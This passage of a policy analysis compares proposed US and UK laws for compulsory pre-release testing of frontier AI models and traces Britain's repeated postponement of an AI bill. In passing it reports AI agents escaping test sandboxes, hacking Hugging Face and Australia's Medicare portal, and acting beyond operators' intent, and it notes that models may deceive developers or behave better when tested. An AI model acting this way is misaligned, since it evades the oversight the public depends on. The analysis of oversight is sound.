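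The bill would also make its thresholds hard to lower. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would review them at least every two years, taking into account advances in algorithms and hardware. The Under Secretary could raise them by regulation, but lowering them would take another Act of Congress. That is a problem because better algorithms let developers reach a given ability with less computation, so a dangerous model might fall below a threshold it would once have exceeded. Allowing only increases makes sense if the worry is that ordinary models will exceed the thresholds as computing gets cheaper.

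A threshold based on what a model can do would avoid some of these difficulties. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, recommends a "capabilities-based" system of this kind. But someone would have to test a model to find out whether the law requires a test. The sensible compromise is to use compute as a simple first filter, and to let the regulator require tests of a smaller model when there is evidence that it has a dangerous ability. This would cover a model capable of hacking even if its training used slightly fewer than 10^26 operations.

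### Who tests and what they may see

The Energy Department has secure facilities and staff who can work with nuclear secrets, so it is well suited to test for some weapons risks. Its advantages are less obvious for testing whether a model deceives its developer. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would give the department unusually deep access, including to training details that AISI's researchers do not get.

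The same access creates a security problem, because a developer's weights are among its most valuable secrets and each additional copy could be stolen. Testers could instead work on the developer's own computers, where they could be allowed to change the model without taking a copy. Either arrangement would be defensible, but the law would have to define access, because a developer could satisfy a vague duty by giving AISI the same account it sells to customers.

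The FRONTIER Act would give much of the work to "independent verification organizations", private bodies that would need a federal licence. An applicant would have to show its independence from the AI industry and submit a plan of the benchmarks and methods it would use. Licensed bodies would assess a very large developer's safety framework, governance, and efforts to monitor and reduce risks. These assessments would be broader than a test of a model but less direct. An assessor might conclude that a company's procedures were excellent without discovering that its latest model could hack into a power station's systems.

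The licensing rules give assessors a good reason to be strict. An organisation could lose its licence if models it had verified did not meet the bill's standard for managing catastrophic risk. It could defend itself by showing that it had identified the failure and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer did not carry out, so it would want to put its objections in writing. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would also report each year on whether the audit industry was still independent of the companies it checked, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

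Under the bill, a developer could pay a private firm to audit its compliance with its own framework, as long as neither has a financial interest in the other. Companies also pay their financial auditors, who have sometimes been reluctant to challenge large clients.

The SAFE AI Act would give government evaluators the kind of place inside AI companies that METR has at Anthropic. Prime Minister Andy Burnham suggested something similar to MPs on 30 November 2026. One of the four principles he set out was independent verification by experts "potentially embedded within the AI labs" (Byrne, 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, asked whether the companies would accept this, given that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's evidence. Burnham replied that he had spoken to the leading companies, including Anthropic, and that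 some people in the industry thought intervention was needed. He did not say that the companies had agreed to his terms. A statute could settle the matter by stating what evaluators may publish and who decides on redactions.

### How long testing may take

A testing law also needs a rule for what happens when the testers run late, as they might have during AISI's pause after the Mythos 5 incident. If developers must wait for testing to finish before releasing a model, delays will hold up the whole industry. If they may release it once a deadline passes, an overworked testing body will let some models through untested.

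The FRONTIER Act would partly avoid the choice by requiring large developers to hire a compliance auditor every year, whether or not they were about to release anything. This would rarely delay a product, but a yearly audit could miss a model that was released and replaced between audits. Anthropic, for example, went from Mythos Preview in April 2026 to Mythos 5.2 in November.

Delaying a model's release can harm both the public and the developer. A model that finds software flaws helps defenders as well as attackers, and one that speeds up medical research might save lives if it were released a few weeks earlier. Delay can also cost the developer a great deal of money. If a model leads the market for only six months, a one-month test takes up a sixth of its most profitable period. Companies with more than one product can absorb this loss better than a newcomer can, so a slow process might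 protect the largest developers from competition.

Much of the delay is avoidable, though. Testers can begin with checkpoints while training continues, then repeat only the tests whose results might have changed. A law could also let trusted organisations use a model during testing, much as Anthropic chose to do with Mythos Preview. A fixed testing period of perhaps 30 days, which the regulator could extend only by giving written reasons, would let companies plan their launches. It would be too short for the slowest biology studies, so testers would have to run those on earlier models and judge whether the new one was different enough to make the results unreliable.

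### What counts as passing

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would require developers to take part in a demanding testing programme and hand over what the Energy Department requests, but it sets no pass mark. If a model performed alarmingly well on a weapons test, the bill would not automatically forbid its release. The government would know about the danger and could warn the public or ask Congress for more powers.

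The FRONTIER Act does set a standard, under which risk mitigation is acceptable if it ensures that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. A catastrophic risk means a foreseeable, material contribution to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve help with a chemical, biological, nuclear or similar weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. Information that is already public in much the same form does not count.

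The difficulty is estimating the probability of harm. Suppose that economists expected a model to produce $20 billion of benefits, and that the only serious danger was an accident costing $500 billion. The model would pass if the chance of an accident were 1%, because the expected loss would be $5 billion, but it would fail at 5%, when the expected loss would be $25 billion. No current test can distinguish between those two probabilities, so two honest assessors could reach opposite verdicts from the same results. The calculation also does not show whether the distribution of benefits and risks is fair, since the people who benefit may not be the people who bear the risk.

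Critics of mandatory testing often object that there is no agreed pass mark. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), an American think tank, raised a similar objection to another framework, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. The institute's reviewers found no agreed methods for evaluating loss of control, AI that improves itself, or even cyber and weapons capabilities. The framework left CAISI to develop the methods later, together with the companies it would be evaluating. It also attached duties to "severe risk" without defining the term. The reviewers pointed to a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents to the government, noting that officials still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years after Congress passed it.

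This is a serious objection to the MONITOR Act, because a regulator that approves releases needs a standard for refusing them. It matters less for a law that compels access and reporting. Testers can usefully tell a government that a model took over a simulated network without agreeing on what score should stop its release. Legislators could start with access and reporting, then add pass marks for particular dangers as the methods improve. They could also require developers to make a convincing case that a model is suitable for release, as the Future of Life Institute recommends. An inconclusive test would then count against the developer, which would make refusals much more common while the science is weak.

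### What follows a failure

The mildest consequence is publicity. A developer might fix a flaw to avoid bad press, but it has less reason to withhold a valuable model over a finding it disputes. Fines add pressure only if they are large enough. An earlier House draft would have imposed $1 million per violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, and industry critics still called its auditing regime aggressive. The Hawley–Blumenthal minimum of $1 million a day is larger, but it would be less than 4% of daily revenue for a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, so the ban on deployment is the more important sanction.

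Onwurah's bar on selling untested models would be fairly easy for courts to apply to a company that charges British customers. It would apply less clearly to a model that anyone can download free, and not at all to one that a company keeps for itself. The bar also doesn't cover models that are tested and perform badly. A statute would have to define "untested" and add a rule for poor results. Otherwise, a developer could comply by submitting a model for testing, ignoring the findings and selling it anyway.

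The Commons committee's power to restrict or halt deployment is more flexible. A regulator could require better safeguards, confine a model to approved users or stop a release, and the developer could then correct the problem and try again. Parliament would need to decide who could use the power and on what evidence. It would also have to give developers a quick appeal, because a wrongful delay of several months might destroy a model's commercial value even if a judge later overturned it. Developers might also withhold models from Britain, a risk that grows with the severity of the power.

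According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the FRONTIER Act would give developers 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident". The Act defines this as unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model, or a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. Deception counts only if it occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Under the post's interpretation, any escape from a testing sandbox is a loss of control, even if nobody gets hurt. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face would then clearly have triggered a report, and so might many minor escapes that the public never hears about. These reports would create a lot of paperwork, but they would also give the government a record of near misses, which it cannot get from tests before release.

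### Internal use and open weights

The proposals treat use inside a company less strictly than release. Under the FRONTIER Act, deployment means making a model available to a third party, and giving someone access mainly to develop or evaluate it does not count. But a large developer's published framework would have to explain how the company decides whether to use a model internally. The company would have to comply with that framework and undergo a yearly audit, though it would choose its own risk thresholds. The Hawley–Blumenthal ban similarly starts when a developer gives someone access to the model outside its own custody, so employees could use the model heavily for weeks before then.

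The Commons committee goes further and asks for controls on internal deployment and training, and for "enforceable containment". Evaluators stationed inside companies, as in the SAFE AI Act, could help enforce these controls because they would be there when staff started using a new model. If testers only visited, the law would have to specify when. One workable trigger would be the first time more than a small research team uses a model for real work. A company could avoid triggering a visit by keeping the team small, but it would then lose most of the commercial benefit of using the model early.

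The FRONTIER Act treats the release of a model's weights as an example of a substantial modification if the release makes a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. A company that had safely offered a model over the internet for a year therefore could not assume that its old assessment covered releasing the weights for download. The Commons committee wants stronger safeguards for any irreversible release. Burnham's fourth principle also supports stronger safeguards, since he told MPs that developers should concentrate powerful models "in the hands of good actors".

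The hardest part is jurisdiction. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes that firms headquartered in the United States and China develop most of the best models, and that Chinese developers increasingly publish their weights. A British regulator could fine a domestic bank for using an untested Chinese model, but it could not make the developer submit the model before release. Like anyone else, AISI could download the published weights and test the model, which would help Britain prepare its defences but would not prevent the release.

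### The imaginary model under two bills

Neither the FRONTIER Act nor the Hawley–Blumenthal bill applies to the model that needed 7.2 × 10^25 operations, even if it is as good at hacking as Mythos Preview. If its developer uses another 3.5 × 10^25 operations on reinforcement learning, the total rises to 1.07 × 10^26 and crosses the American threshold. Over the past three years the developer has earned $3 billion and spent $12 billion on AI development.

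Under the FRONTIER Act, the company counts as a large developer but not a very large one, because its revenue is below $5 billion. It has to publish a safety framework within a year of the law's enactment or 90 days after first qualifying as a large developer, whichever is later. The framework covers how the company identifies dangerous capabilities, protects its model weights and uses outside assessors. The company also has to hire an independent auditor to check its compliance. Only very large developers need the fuller assessment by a licensed organisation, so this company is exempt. If an agent built on the model escapes from a test during internal use, and this counts as loss of control, the company should report it to the government within three days. Otherwise the company can release the model when its own framework permits, subject to any power the government has to block the release.

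The Hawley–Blumenthal bill has no such revenue or spending criteria. If the Energy Department counts the reinforcement learning as training, the company must join the testing programme before it deploys the model, and give the department the weights if it requests them. The government learns much more about this model than it would under the FRONTIER Act. But it does not automatically learn about the agent's escape, which happened before deployment, and a worrying test result does not by itself prevent the release. A law that combined the FRONTIER Act's disclosure rules with the Hawley–Blumenthal bill's access rules would leave fewer gaps than either bill.

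### False assurance

Even a well-designed test can do harm if people trust it too much. A hospital might relax its own checks on a model that had passed a government test, and a developer might cite the pass in court after an accident. The Atlantic Council's *AI is sprinting past human control. Can testing and evaluation catch up?* (2026) says frontier AI exposes the limits of today's testing systems. Making imperfect tests compulsory would give them official approval without improving them.

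An official pass might also mislead people about what the testers had looked for. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) is mainly about discrimination, invasions of privacy and sexual deepfakes. A model could do badly on all of these and still pass a test for weapons and hacking. The committee of MPs and Lords members also complains that powerful developers can pass liability on to the less powerful organisations that use their systems. An official pass that protected developers from lawsuits would make that problem worse.

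A law can reduce the danger by requiring a report instead of a certificate. The report would list the model version, the tests, the level of access and the risks that nobody examined. Parliament could also state that passing the tests does not affect a developer's liability. Some users would still take "tested by the government" to mean "safe", but they may do so already because developers advertise their cooperation with AISI under the voluntary system.

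Ministers have sometimes preferred to regulate AI at the point of use, where a specialist regulator can check how a hospital or bank applies it. Narayan gave that answer in April 2026 to a question about independent safety assessments (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). This approach works well for catching an inaccurate diagnosis or an unfair loan decision, but it does nothing to stop a criminal who uses a model to attack a hospital, because the criminal will not report to a regulator. For that kind of misuse, the developer is the last party the law can easily reach before release.

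### AISI as partner and regulator

ControlAI, a campaign group, proposes turning AISI into an independent regulator with authority to enforce safety standards. AISI has the technical staff, and a new body would take years to recruit as good a team. But developers share information with AISI partly because it helps them and cannot punish them. If AISI became a regulator, an engineer who now mentions a strange result informally might have to consult a lawyer first. AISI might also go easy on a company whose cooperation it needed for research.

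A British AI law could leave testing with AISI and give enforcement to another body, which could order a test and act on the findings. Britain already divides aviation work this way. The Civil Aviation Authority regulates airlines, while a separate Air Accidents Investigation Branch investigates crashes without assigning blame, which makes it easier for pilots and engineers to speak openly. AI companies would still become somewhat less candid with AISI, because they would know its results might lead to a ban. The regulator would also need enough experts of its own to question AISI's conclusions, and those experts are scarce.

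### Capacity

Metreweli put AISI's funding at 0.004% of what the world spends on AI. AiSeek's *MI6 chief warns of AI-driven threats as Russian deaths pass 600,000* (2026) gives the amounts as £80 million a year and more than £2 trillion. The percentage is not a good measure of whether AISI could run a compulsory scheme, because much of the £2 trillion pays for chips, buildings and electricity, and a body that tests models does not need the budget of a company that builds them.

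AISI studied more than 30 systems in its first two years, or about 15 a year. At that pace, £80 million would provide roughly £5 million per system if AISI did nothing else. That is enough for a substantial examination, but very little compared with the $10 billion that a very large developer is expected to have spent in three years under the FRONTIER Act. Staffing is probably a bigger obstacle than money. The Tony Blair Institute reports that many British regulators lack technical AI expertise, resources and powers, so AISI could not just pass the work to them.

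A compulsory scheme would also make the workload harder to control. AISI can now choose to test only the most important models, whereas a statute might require it to test every model above a threshold, including minor updates. Parliament could let AISI clear some models after a short screening. It could also make developers pay fees, as medicines regulators do. Fees would let the budget grow with the number of models, but a testing body that depended on them would have a reason to please the developers.

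### The comparison with aircraft and medicines

Supporters of testing laws often point out that nobody may sell a new airliner or medicine without official approval. The comparison is fair as an argument about who should decide whether a product is safe to sell. In both industries, the public bears risks it cannot assess and the manufacturer has a strong financial interest in selling the product, so legislators decided long ago not to rely on the manufacturer's word alone.

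The comparison with drug approval is less useful for deciding what the test should be. A drug company seeks approval for a fixed substance, at a stated dose, for a particular illness. Its trials can take years, and the patients in them are physically similar to those who will later take the drug. A frontier model has no single intended use, its developer may change it within weeks, and some users will actively try to make it do harm. A model may also behave better when it detects that it is being tested, which a drug cannot do.

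Aircraft engineers can also measure how often parts fail and calculate whether a combination of failures is rare enough. For the worst failures, regulators look for a chance of around one in a billion per flight hour. Nobody can calculate a comparable number for a language model. Even mature certification can go wrong. The US Federal Aviation Administration approved Boeing's 737 MAX after delegating much of the detailed work to Boeing's own employees. Two crashes then killed 346 people, and the FAA grounded the aircraft for 20 months. The case is a warning about assessors who are too close to a manufacturer and a reason to want the power to withdraw a product after approval, at least for models whose weights are not public.

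The history of British drug regulation is a closer parallel to the present situation than the drug approval process is. After the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children worldwide, the government set up the Committee on Safety of Drugs in 1963. The committee had no legal powers, but drug companies promised through their trade associations not to market a new medicine against its advice. The Medicines Act 1968 replaced this voluntary arrangement with compulsory licensing, which began in 1971.

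## How Britain promised an AI law and postponed it

Compulsory licensing of medicines began eight years after Britain set up its voluntary committee. AISI is now three years old, and Britain still has no equivalent law for frontier models. Conservative and Labour ministers have both accepted that Britain would eventually need binding rules for developers. Newspapers have reported at least two attempts to prepare them since the Bletchley summit, but neither produced a bill. Ministers gave some of the reasons in speeches and evidence to Parliament. Others, including the best known, come from newspapers quoting unnamed sources.

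### The Conservatives rely on existing regulators

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set out its AI policy in a March 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. Existing regulators, such as Ofcom for online services and the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, would apply five principles in their own fields: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way to challenge decisions. The government proposed no new regulator or legal duties. Ministers argued that rigid laws made too early could hold back innovation and soon go out of date. They expected to introduce a law later requiring regulators to consider the principles if the voluntary approach proved too weak.

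The policy left nobody responsible for a general-purpose model before someone put it to a particular use. Sunak defended the policy on 26 October 2023, a week before the Bletchley summit, by asking how the government could write sensible laws for something "we don't yet fully understand". In the same speech he announced AISI, which was meant to help the state learn about the models before it legislated.

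The policy began to shift in February 2024, when the government made a case for future binding requirements on the few companies that develop the most capable general-purpose systems, though it still declined to legislate. In April the Financial Times reported that officials had started to draft a law, which might require those companies to give the government evidence of their safety tests. Sunak called a general election the next month, before the government had published a bill. The election also ended a bill from Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, that would have created an AI authority. It had passed the Lords without the government's support.

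### Labour's promise

In February 2024 Peter Kyle, then Labour's technology spokesman, promised to replace the voluntary testing code with a statutory one and make companies release their test data. The party's June manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", but did not mention tests or a date.

Labour won the election on 4 July, and Keir Starmer became prime minister. In the King's Speech on 17 July, the government said only that it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models. None of the roughly 40 bills it listed was about AI. Even the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was listed, took almost 16 months to reach Parliament, so an unlisted AI bill with no agreed contents was unlikely to arrive sooner.

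Kyle, by then technology secretary, was more definite in November 2024. He told a Financial Times conference that a law would come within the next year. The law would make the voluntary testing agreements legally binding and turn AISI into an arm's-length body, more independent of ministers. No British minister seems to have described the planned law as clearly in public since.

### The postponement of February 2025

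On 24 February 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers had postponed the bill because they wanted to align with the Trump administration. Labour sources told the paper that ministers had hoped to publish it before Christmas but now did not expect to do so before the summer. They also said ministers feared that regulation would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. The Guardian expected the bill to require developers to hand over large models for AISI to test.

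The government did not confirm the reason. Its public position was that it remained committed to legislation and would consult on its proposals.

The timing fits the Guardian's account. Two weeks earlier, at the Paris AI summit, Vice-President JD Vance had warned other governments against excessive regulation, and Britain had joined the United States in declining to sign the summit's declaration. Downing Street denied that it was following the Americans. But one of the Guardian's sources said there were no firm proposals for what the law would contain, so a bill would not have been ready by Christmas whoever was the American president. The wish to please Washington probably helps explain why ministers were content to wait, but it is a weaker explanation for why they had nothing to publish.

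### A wider bill and the copyright dispute

In June 2025 the Guardian reported a longer delay. Kyle now wanted a comprehensive bill covering copyright as well as safety, and it would not be ready before the next King's Speech, which several sources expected around May 2026.

Copyright was much more contentious. Developers train models on enormous quantities of text, images and music, and other people own the rights to much of it. In December 2024 ministers had proposed letting developers use this material unless the owner opted out. Musicians, authors and newspapers objected, and in the spring of 2025 the House of Lords repeatedly voted to add protections for them to a separate data bill. Parliament finally passed the bill in June, leaving the main dispute unresolved but requiring the government to report on it within nine months.

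There was a political case for combining copyright with AI testing, since peers would probably have tried to attach copyright amendments to any AI bill. But it meant that a fairly narrow measure, aimed at perhaps ten companies, had to wait for two large industries to settle a dispute. Neither side had any particular interest in whether AISI could test models for help with weapons.

Kyle left the technology department in September 2025. His successor, Liz Kendall, promised the Commons science committee appropriate legislation to fill any gaps in the rules for AI. This promise was looser than Kyle's, because ministers would first have to agree that there was a gap.

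### What Narayan told MPs and peers in February 2026

Kanishka Narayan, who became a minister in Kendall's department that September, explained the government's approach to MPs and peers on 25 February 2026. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' transcript, *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026), which Narayan had not had a chance to correct, shows that the government did not think it had a large gap to fill.

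Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, asked which regulators could block an AI system if they found significant risks early on. Narayan's main example was data protection law, which sets conditions for decisions made entirely by machines. He said most other regulators check after release whether a product has complied with the law. Chakrabarti replied that three regulators had told the committee they could not refuse approval to a new AI product. Narayan pointed to AISI and called the combination of early testing and later enforcement an appropriate starting position. Under this combination, however, neither AISI nor the regulators can refuse approval.

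Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee, asked whether the government had completed the gap analysis MPs first requested in 2023. Narayan said he had not seen a single analysis covering all of AI. His department looked for particular harms and acted on them. For example, it had found that the Online Safety Act did not cover some chatbots, and had sought powers in another bill to correct this. That method works when people have already suffered the harm and can describe it, as bereaved parents had done to ministers, but it is much less likely to prompt a law against a danger that has not yet injured anyone.

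Onwurah also asked about putting AISI on a statutory footing. Narayan replied that AISI's access to models was unparalleled and that he had seen no reason to change its design, though he would keep the matter under review. He welcomed a shift in the wider discussion, which he said had been "very insular, elite" at Bletchley, and said governments were now more interested in the harms people experience every day.

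### The 2026 King's Speech

The King's Speech came on 13 May 2026, about when the Guardian's sources had predicted, but it did not include the comprehensive AI bill. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Cyber security* (2026) reports that the government carried over the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which it had introduced the previous November. FTI Consulting's *King's Speech 2026* (2026) describes that bill as the most significant measure in an agenda that also covered digital identity and national security.

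AI was part of the government's case for the cyber bill. The day before the speech, the technology department warned that AI was enabling cyberattacks at a speed and scale impossible a year earlier, according to MLex's *UK cybersecurity reform imposing tighter rules to feature in new legislative agenda* (2026). The government planned to make hospitals, power companies and other likely targets defend themselves better. Ministers were also preparing a Regulators (Growth Objective) Bill, which would let companies try new products under relaxed rules. The business minister Blair McDougall expected regulators to use it heavily for AI.

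### The case for voluntary access

Narayan gave his fullest defence of the voluntary system on 8 July, when Starmer was about to leave office. Charlie Maynard, a Liberal Democrat MP, asked whether it was satisfactory that AISI had no statutory authority to see models before their release. The exchange appears in the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). (The committee has since changed its name and published *Guardrails for growth*.)

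Narayan said that the outcome mattered more than the legal mechanism. To his knowledge, no country outside the United States had used a statute to obtain access to models before deployment. Britain was the only country outside the United States with such access to the closed models of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. None of these companies was incorporated in Britain or trained its models there, he said, so they must be cooperating because AISI was good at its work. Anyone who wanted to change the arrangement therefore had to show that doing so would not endanger this access. He did not rule out a statute "at some point".

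This argument is serious, because a badly designed law could make Britain lose something valuable, but it does not fully support Narayan's conclusion. If no other country had obtained access by statute, that may only be because hardly any had tried. Parliament could also keep the present agreements and create a reserve power to be used only when a developer refused access. A company that already shared its models would then have little reason to leave.

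Narayan himself called Britain's access "very tenuous". Liam Byrne, the committee's chair, had observed earlier in the session that the United States had delayed British access to some advanced models in recent weeks. Maynard added that AISI had been unable to verify the effectiveness of GPT-5.5's final configuration, and that its tests of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had produced only interim results because the testing period was so short. Narayan disputed that AISI had been unable to evaluate the models, and offered the committee more detail. Both claims can be true, because AISI can carry out a substantial evaluation and still run out of time for part of it. A statutory minimum testing period would help with that shortage of time.

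Maynard then quoted a government report, *AI Scenarios 2030*, which said that AI could cause "potentially even existential harms" if the government did not intervene. Narayan considered that outcome improbable but took it seriously because the damage would be so great. He agreed that Britain could not stop the American models from coming out. He said it could not stop capable open-weight models from China either, so it had to concentrate on understanding the risks and making itself harder to attack. Better defences are worth having under any policy, but knowing in advance what a new model can do remains just as useful.

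### Starmer's lapsed plan

On 18 September 2026 the Guardian reported that Starmer's ministers had begun work on making pre-release testing compulsory, but that the work had lapsed. Andy Burnham, who succeeded Starmer that summer, then abolished the department responsible, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

Narayan did not hint at such a plan in his evidence. In February he saw no reason to change AISI's design, and in July he asked what the reason for changing it would be. The Guardian's account could still be right, because ministers rarely disclose a policy before agreeing it, and officials often prepare laws that nobody introduces. Without a published draft or consultation, outsiders cannot tell whether Starmer's government was close to a bill or had only begun to discuss one.

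If the Guardian has the order of events right, the abolition did not cause the plan to lapse. But it may make the plan harder to revive, because a testing bill would probably involve three departments. Burnham put AISI in the Cabinet Office and promoted Narayan, who now attends Cabinet and works for both the Cabinet Office and an enlarged business department. The cyber minister is in the third department, which covers digital policy, culture, media and sport.

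Supporters of a law had some reason to expect more from Burnham. Byrne told the July hearing that, according to the Financial Times, the incoming prime minister's team was worried about an American-centred policy of "unfettered tech boosterism". But *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI* (Khan, 2026) reports that Burnham has said he had to be persuaded to have a Cabinet minister for AI.

### The incidents of summer 2026 and the copyright argument

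The new government soon had to respond to a series of incidents. On 4 September, Onwurah asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still enough. In a written statement to Parliament three days later, *Artificial intelligence update* (2026), he described cases at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI in which AI agents had worked for hours or days with little supervision and done things their operators had not intended. More cases followed, and by early October there were reports of agents from American laboratories attacking government bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada.

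Narayan continued to emphasise defence in public. *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to ‘harden and build defenses’* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that message on 28 September, during Labour's annual conference in Liverpool. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026), published by openDemocracy, examined a new argument against an AI bill that Narayan made at the conference. He said he was not going to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" because Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He argued that the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it, and that copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there.

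The legal part of this argument is weak. Breese reports that John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, told Tech Policy Press that Narayan was "overstating the position". A developer can lawfully train on material it owns or has licensed. Training without permission may infringe copyright, but it is unlikely to be a crime, and the usual consequence is a civil claim from the owner.

More importantly, copyright law does not restrict the models Britain is worried about. The picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London, but by the time of the trial it accepted that there was no evidence of training in Britain and dropped that part of its case. American companies can likewise train their models in the United States and sell access to British customers. Even a complete ban on training in Britain would not enable AISI to find out whether any of those models could help someone attack a hospital.

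By then the public explanations for waiting had changed several times. The explanations in the table below come from ministers unless otherwise noted in the last column.

| When | Reason for not legislating yet | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Early laws could hold back innovation, and the government did not yet understand the technology | White paper; Sunak's speech |
| February 2025 | Ministers wanted to align with the Trump administration and attract AI companies | Reported only: unnamed Labour sources in the Guardian |
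| June 2025 | Kyle wanted a wider bill that included copyright | Reported in the Guardian |
| February 2026 | Existing regulators can deal with specific harms, and AISI's design works | Narayan's evidence to the Joint Committee on Human Rights |
| July 2026 | AISI already gets access, and a change might endanger it | Narayan's evidence to the Business and Trade Committee |
| September 2026 | Britain cannot build superintelligence, and copyright law already forbids training a frontier language model | Narayan at the Labour conference, as reported by Breese |

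The documented reasons for delay are hard to reconcile. In 2023 Sunak argued that the state knew too little about frontier models to legislate. Three years later Narayan argued that the state had become so good at studying them that it might not need to. Either argument could be right for its time, but together they leave no obvious point when a government would know enough to legislate and still think a law worthwhile.

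The reason reported in February 2025 now has some support on the record. Narayan told the Business and Trade Committee that having none of the leading companies in Britain "does limit the policy space", though he did not say that Britain was waiting for Trump's approval. That constraint can affect a government even without instructions from Washington.

### "Legislate wherever necessary"

Narayan sounded more ready to act in a speech at Imperial College London on 12 October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026). He said "We will legislate wherever necessary" and that the government would not rely on law alone, but he did not say what would make a law necessary. He told developers not to release a system if they could not adequately control its risks, the rule that a release block would enforce.

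Narayan compared AISI to the factory inspectorate of 1833. Parliament had already passed laws to protect children in mills, he said, but they achieved little because the state could not enforce them, and four inspectors were a modest beginning. The comparison is useful, but it supports a testing law more than he suggested. The Factory Act that created the inspectors also gave them the right to enter a mill without the owner's consent. AISI has no such right, though it has far more expertise than the four inspectors had.

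The measures announced that day were mostly defensive. Narayan and two other ministers would use frontier models to find weaknesses in government systems, after two pilots had helped find and fix more than 1,000. AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre would work out how to respond to a serious incident involving AI agents, which might spread faster than the emergencies governments usually prepare for. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) also promised support for AI verification, which means checking claims about how a company built and tested a system.

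AISI had meanwhile resumed testing the newest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Trump administration had previously blocked testers outside the United States from seeing such models, according to Muncaster (2026), in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. The block weakened the argument that British expertise was enough to secure access, since AISI was no less expert than before.

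The only legislative step was to consider changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Ministers wanted the bill to cover loss of control and the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses.

### What the cyber bill covers

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill updates rules from 2018 for organisations whose failure would disrupt everyday life. It tightens security duties for essential services such as health, energy and water, and extends the rules to data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT. Organisations covered by the bill would have to report a serious attack within 24 hours and could face larger fines. According to Travers Smith's *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*, organisations in the new categories are covered wherever they are established, if they provide the relevant services in Britain.

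Developing a frontier model is not one of these services. A developer that also ran a large data centre in Britain might come within the rules, but its duties would concern the security of the data centre and would not require anyone to find out what the model could do.

Less directly, the bill also lets a regulator designate a company as a critical supplier if an essential service depends on it and a failure could seriously disrupt the economy or daily life. On 19 October the government added an amendment on AI. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes its purpose as helping the government understand how AI-related cyber incidents happen and stop them from happening again. Ministers would consult industry and set the details later by regulation.

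Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the amendment much more broadly. Smith argues that if an energy company used an AI model, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier, wherever in the world it was based. The government could then inspect the developer, test its systems or make it test its own models, and penalise it for refusing. Smith opposes the amendment and was writing an opinion piece, and the official descriptions mention incidents rather than inspections. But Smith is right that a broad power to make regulations can lead to rules that Parliament barely discussed when it granted the power. The government introduced the amendment so late that, in Smith's view, Parliament had only one real chance to examine it, on 26 October.

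Smith also warns that regulation already delays British access to new models, citing research by the Centre for the Governance of AI. The research found that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of releases in Britain and 11% in the European Union, compared with the United States. Britain had no frontier AI law, so its 7% must reflect other rules or commercial choices.

Even on Smith's reading, the bill would not amount to mandatory testing of frontier models. Suppose an American company releases a powerful new model to the British public in January, and a water company starts using it to control pumps in March. Nobody would have to examine the model in January. In March a regulator could consider whether the developer had become a critical supplier, and regulations might by then let the government demand tests, but the public, including any criminals, would already have had the model for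 two months. A developer qualifies only if an important customer depends on its model, so a dangerous model that no essential service used might never be covered.

Reporting rules would be a smaller gain, and their value depends on definitions ministers have yet to write. Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks told Muncaster that the rules' success would depend on which organisations they covered and what counted as frontier AI or as an incident. Organisations can also report only the incidents they notice. Baker pointed out that an OpenAI agent's intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal had taken months to come to light.

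The House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). At the end of the month the government was still promising to pass the bill, more than 28 months after first announcing it.

### After the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions

On 30 November Burnham confirmed to a committee of senior MPs that hackers had attacked the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays pensions and benefits and has a budget of about £320 billion a year. He said the speed and nature of the attack suggested the use of AI tools, though investigations were continuing. He ordered an urgent inquiry into the cause of the attack and a rapid review of every department's cyber defences. Until investigators identify the tools used, nobody can say whether testing a model before release would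 have made a difference.

The attack also exposed a gap in the cyber bill, which did not cover government services. The Prime Minister's Office promised an amendment, but it would only commit ministers to review whether the new rules should apply to those services. It may seem odd that a private water company would have to report an attack within 24 hours while the government's largest spending department would not.

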